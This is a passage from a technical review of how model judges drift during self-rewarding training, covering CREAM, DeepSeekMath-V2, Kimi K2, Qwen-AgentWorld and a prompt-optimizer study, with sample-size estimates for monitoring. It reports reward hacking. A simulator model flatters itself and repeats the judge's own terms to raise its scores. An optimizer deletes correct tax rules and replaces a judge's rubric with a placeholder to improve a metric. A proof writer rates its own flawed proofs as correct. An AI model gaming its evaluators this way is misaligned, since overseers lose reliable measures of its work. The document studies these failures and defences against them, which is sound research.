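Ordinary DPO keeps raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, even if the judge could hardly tell which was better. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspected that errors from such pairs build up over rounds. Their method trains with less confidence in the preference labels when the current model and its predecessor rank responses differently. It uses no written judgments. As in DICE, a response scores highly if training has made it more probable, but CREAM always compares against the original model $p_0$.

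1. The actor writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The current model $p_t$ gives each response the score $\log p_t(y) - \log p_0(y)$.
3. The previous model $p_{t-1}$ scores the same responses in the same way.
4. For each prompt, Kendall's correlation $\tau$ compares the two rankings. The average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts is the consistency rate $C$, which is the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order.
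5. The current model's highest- and lowest-ranked responses become the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.
6. Training minimizes a mixture of the DPO loss for this pair and the DPO loss for the same pair reversed:

$$C\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l, y_w)$$

Let $u$ be $\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The slope of the mixture with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - C$, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the labeled order a probability of $C$. If $C$ is 0.8, training stops increasing $u$ when that probability reaches 80%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing it.

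The researchers trained a Llama 3 model for five rounds, mostly on prompts from five sets of science, social-reasoning and grade-school math questions. They then measured its average accuracy on test questions from the same sets. The ordinary version used the same scores but always set $C$ to 1.

| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, accuracy | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
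| CREAM, accuracy | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |
| CREAM, consistency rate | – | 0.39 or 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Ordinary training peaked in round 1 and ended almost 12 points below the seed model. CREAM peaked in round 3 and lost less than a point afterwards.

The paper gives two values for the first consistency rate, and the difference matters because if $C$ is below 0.5, the loss favors the reversed order and training pushes the model away from its own ranking. In the first round, comparing the original model with itself would give every response a score of zero, so the method ranks that model's responses by $\log p_0(y)$ instead. The current model's score subtracts this same quantity, which tends to make the two rankings disagree, so a low $C$ in the first round needn't mean that the judge is unreliable.

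Wang, He and colleagues also tried simpler ways of making training less confident. When they fixed $C$ at a value chosen by search, accuracy after round 2 was 81.29%, compared with 80.71% for ordinary training and 83.37% for the full method, which measures $C$. Measuring $C$ therefore seems to matter. But the search included 0.9, close to the measured 0.92, so part of the difference may come from the first round or from chance in training.

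The method applies the same $C$ to every pair, so it doesn't distinguish good labels from bad ones. When the researchers used each prompt's own consistency instead, accuracy after round 2 fell to 82.24%. They attribute this to noise, which is plausible because five responses form only ten pairs. Still, the results are stronger evidence that overconfident training harms the actor than that inconsistency identifies the judge's mistakes.

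A judge prompted to score responses, as in the original self-rewarding method, gained less. Its accuracy after round 2 was 77.17% without consistency regularization and 80.59% with it. Regularization prevented the decline but left the model about where it had started.

### Consistent models can share mistakes

Consistency between successive judges would be good evidence of accuracy only if they made mostly independent mistakes. This is unlikely, because each model starts from the previous one's weights and trains on its labels. Both judges could, for example, wrongly rank the tidy twelve-minute egg recipe first.

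The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes successive models share. Wang, He and colleagues tested how accurately their models ranked pairs with known labels, using RewardBench and responses generated during self-training. CREAM did better than ordinary training, but accuracy never exceeded 70%. Suppose that two successive models each order 70% of pairs correctly and agree on 92%. They disagree on 8%, and each is right on half of those. Both are right on 66% of pairs and both are wrong on 26%, so they share 26 of every 30 mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 58% of pairs.

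The accuracy and consistency figures come from different sets of responses, so the overlap could be somewhat larger or smaller. But the training target in this example is clearly too high, because the method trains the model to be 92% confident in labels that are right 70% of the time. The judge's accuracy would be a better target, but measuring it requires outside labels.

Consistency can also rise because the model has almost stopped changing. A frozen judge would have a consistency rate of 1 regardless of its accuracy.

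The weaker model, Llama 2, did better when the researchers compared its rankings with those of an outside reward model instead of its predecessor. Its average accuracy after round 1 was 50.2%, against 48.8% with ordinary CREAM. Llama 3 did not benefit from this change. Better labels helped the weak judge far more than greater caution about its own labels. When the outside reward model did all the ranking, with help from the correct answers in the question sets, Llama 2 reached 59.35% after round 2, against 50.51% with CREAM.

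### Judges retrained on outside labels

Outside labels can correct the judge's shared mistakes as well as its random ones. The simplest version, used in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, reinforces judgments that reach a verdict known to be right, though these judgments can still rest on bad reasoning.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this problem in a system that writes mathematical proofs. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A model called the verifier then learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. If it predicted $s'$ and the expert score was $s$, its reward was

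$$R = f\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ is a rating of the verifier's analysis by a second judge, the meta-verifier, which had learned from experts' ratings of such analyses. Without $m$, a verifier that correctly scored a flawed proof as 0.5 would earn full reward even if it had invented the flaw. Unlike the meta-judge in meta-rewarding, this second judge had outside labels of its own.

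Adding $m$ raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, but didn't change the accuracy of its scores. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so the rise isn't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

In each iteration, the researchers train the verifier, then train a proof writer that starts from the verifier's weights. They combine both abilities in one model before retraining the verifier. This could counter forgetting, because the verifier gets new practice in every iteration. It could also keep the verifier from becoming outdated, because the practice includes proofs by the improved writer.

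Expert labels became harder to obtain as the proofs improved, so the researchers automated the labeling:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the proof gets full marks.
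5. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two iterations. Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If it never detects the flaw, more analyses make no difference, and the next verifier is trained on a label that marks the flawed proof as perfect.

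Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgments well, but they don't say how often the two agreed or give the verifier's accuracy at each iteration. Experts gave the final system's best proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate math competition. The proofs of fully solved problems had also passed all 64 of the model's own checks. These results suggest that the final judge was useful for selecting proofs, but they don't show how its accuracy changed during training.

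One observation supports keeping the judge separate from the writer. When the writer produced a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct despite flaws that the verifier found easily. The researchers therefore gave this self-assessment about a quarter of the weight in the writer's reward and used the separate verifier to check the self-assessment.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) extended the use of outside labels to open-ended tasks. According to Kimi's announcement, the model acts as its own critic on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing research reports. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the method, explains that the critic first learns from preference data and then compares responses using several rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the critic also trains on tasks with checkable answers.

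Training Kimi K2's critic on tasks with checkable answers could preserve skills that it also needs for tasks without them, such as noticing a contradiction. It may do little to correct a preference for a confident tone, because tone doesn't affect whether a math answer is right. The published benchmark scores measure Kimi K2's performance on tasks, so they can't show whether its critic continued to agree with people.

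Outside labels can also be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to raise that model's score. In one such system, used for contract review, a data-processing error had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the instructions because this improved agreement with the label.

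### Rule-based checks beside a model judge

Rules can check some parts of a response without a model's judgment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a model judge with rules to train language models that simulate computer environments. Given a command, for example, the model predicts what a terminal would display. The judge rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The score is the average rating times five, up to a maximum of 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives it either 0 or 25.

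The model learned to praise itself in its predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making the simulation more accurate.

In response, the researchers combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the real output was predictable, so praise there did not raise the score. They also gave the judge only the marked prediction, without the model's reasoning.

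The 9 to 1 ratio may not be enough by itself. If it weights the two scores, failing the program's check lowers the reward by at most 2.5 points, while praise that raises the judge's average rating by one point adds 4.5. The praise would therefore still increase the total reward, and if it left the checked part intact, there would be no penalty. Requiring an exact match probably matters more, because it directly removes the reward for praise. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the mixed reward as stable but doesn't separate the effects of the three measures or report the judge's accuracy over time.

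Giving the judge the true output did not guarantee a useful reward. In one version, the judge saw the true output and chose whether the current model's prediction or the starting model's was closer to it. Training progressed slowly because each verdict carried little information and verdicts became unstable when both predictions were plausible. Rentschler and Roberts had more success with true answers for 1% of their prompts, but each of those answers was a single number.

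Wahi uses rules to block changes outright instead of giving the rules a small weight, so a change that fails them can't take effect even if the model judge approves it. Over roughly 50 iterations, these rule checks and the tests that followed them stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a system's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Rules can also fail. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimizer replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the program substituted a score of 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an unreadable judgment earns 0, so the model can't gain by disrupting the judge.

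### A judge that agreed on 15 cases

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of software quality by revising its instructions. After tuning on 15 code repositories, the judge gave the same score as the reference on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched the reference on 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories.

The full set appears to include the 15 tuning cases. If so, the judge matched 12 of those (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Fitting the instructions to a few cases probably explains part of the gap, but the labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored the first 15 repositories, and a model calibrated to those scores labeled the remaining 39. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, and the judge's agreement with people on new cases is unknown.

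Even without tuning, 15 cases would have been too few, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%.

The full set was also too small to compare versions of the judge reliably. Over six rounds of revision, the judge matched 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 of the 54 labels. Wahi attributes the last gain to asking for the reasoning before the score, a sensible instruction that Yuan and colleagues' judge already followed. But even if the new version had gained five matches and lost none, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

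### How many labels it takes to detect drift

A monitoring set needs fixed responses, to show whether the judge has changed, and new responses from the current actor, to show whether the judge can still grade them accurately. People should rank both kinds, and developers should keep them out of training. If developers repeatedly use the same set to choose settings, its results will overstate the judge's accuracy, as with the 15 repositories.

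To detect a fall of 3 points on the fixed responses, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,q}{0.03^2}$$

Here $q$ is the share of pairs on which the two judges give different verdicts. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If $q$ is 0.2, $n$ is about 1,740.

| Test | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Same pairs, 10% of verdicts change | 870 |
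| Same pairs, 20% of verdicts change | 1,740 |
| Same pairs, 30% of verdicts change | 2,610 |
| Same pairs, 20% change, 3.4 pairs per prompt | 3,000 |
| Different pairs in each round, agreement near 65% | 4,000 per round |

The fourth row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same prompt, as in the earlier clustering example. The meta-rewarding test used 640 pairs. If 20% of verdicts changed, a test of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about 5 points or more. Clustering would raise this minimum to about 6.5 points, about twice the fall measured in round 3.

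If people mislabel 10% of pairs at random, a real fall of 3 points appears as 2.4, and the number of pairs needed to detect it rises from 1,740 to about 2,720. Checking after each of four rounds also raises the chance of a false alarm. Keeping that chance near 5% across all four checks requires a stricter threshold and about 2,480 pairs, even with perfect labels.

The current actor's responses need new labels each round, but keeping a copy of the seed judge can reduce how many are needed. If the seed judge and the current judge both score the same new responses, about 1,740 labeled pairs are again enough to compare the two judges. Detecting whether the latest responses are harder to judge than the previous round's still takes about 4,000 labeled pairs from each round.

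Developers can detect some warning signs without new human labels. They can track the judge's average score and its share of ties on the fixed responses in every round, then collect more rankings if either changes sharply. Another simple check is to use Wahi's *canary cases*, which are test items that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score suggests the answers have leaked. A judge's test set could include a few pairs with deliberately reversed labels for the same purpose.

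### The costs of freezing, retraining and stopping early

Freezing the judge is the least resource-intensive way to keep its weights from changing. It requires no new labels, and because scoring happens before training, the frozen copy mainly needs storage. But a frozen judge can't adapt to the actor, which may learn to exploit it, as in Zhou's math experiment. Frozen majority-vote labels avoid this problem only where each question has a single answer.

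Retraining lets the judge adapt, but each round then needs reliable labels and more compute. The new judge may also lose abilities that the old one had. *Reward Engine* (2026) combines freezing with the ability to adapt. It tests an evaluator on counterexamples before use, freezes it while it supplies rewards, and accepts a repair only after checking it on past cases. This check can show whether fixing one mistake has brought back another.

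*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) changes the judge's rubric, rather than its model weights, between rounds. It rewrites criteria that are true of nearly every attempt, because they no longer separate good work from bad. In the egg example, a criterion about clear organization would stop helping once every response was well organized. But the method still needs a source of correct outcomes to identify which attempts succeeded. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), similarly recommends combining a model's critiques with outside validation where possible.

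Stopping early saves computation and avoids later damage, but gives up later improvement. In the CREAM experiment, stopping ordinary training after round 1 would have kept accuracy at 80.99% instead of letting it fall to 68.59%, but 80.99% is still 2.7 points below CREAM's best result. The meta-rewarding actor kept winning more comparisons after its judge's agreement with people had peaked, so stopping at that peak would have produced a weaker actor by that measure. Developers have to train at least one round past the peak to recognize it, and they need enough labels to distinguish a real fall from chance.

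### Agreement with people and task scores

| Remedy | Effect on the actor | Evidence about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency regularization | Accuracy stayed above the seed model's for five rounds | Better ranking than with ordinary training, at most 70% accurate |
| Retraining only a judge, on labels fixed in advance | No actor in the experiment | Agreement with people flat on one test and higher on another over five rounds |
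| Retraining a proof verifier as the writer improves | Strong competition results, graded by experts | Agreement with experts described as good, without figures |
| Training a critic on checkable tasks, Kimi K2 | Strong benchmark results | No published measure of drift |
| Rule-based checks in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Stable training | No published measure of drift |
| Freezing the judge | Stable in some experiments, declining in others | Constant on fixed responses, sometimes worse on the trained actor's |
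| Stopping early | Avoids later decline and later gains | Keeps the best measured agreement |

Only one experiment has directly measured a judge's agreement with people and found that it held over several rounds. The experiment trained only the judge, so no actor could exploit it, and every round restarted from the original model. No loop that trained an actor and a judge together has shown the same result with human labels.
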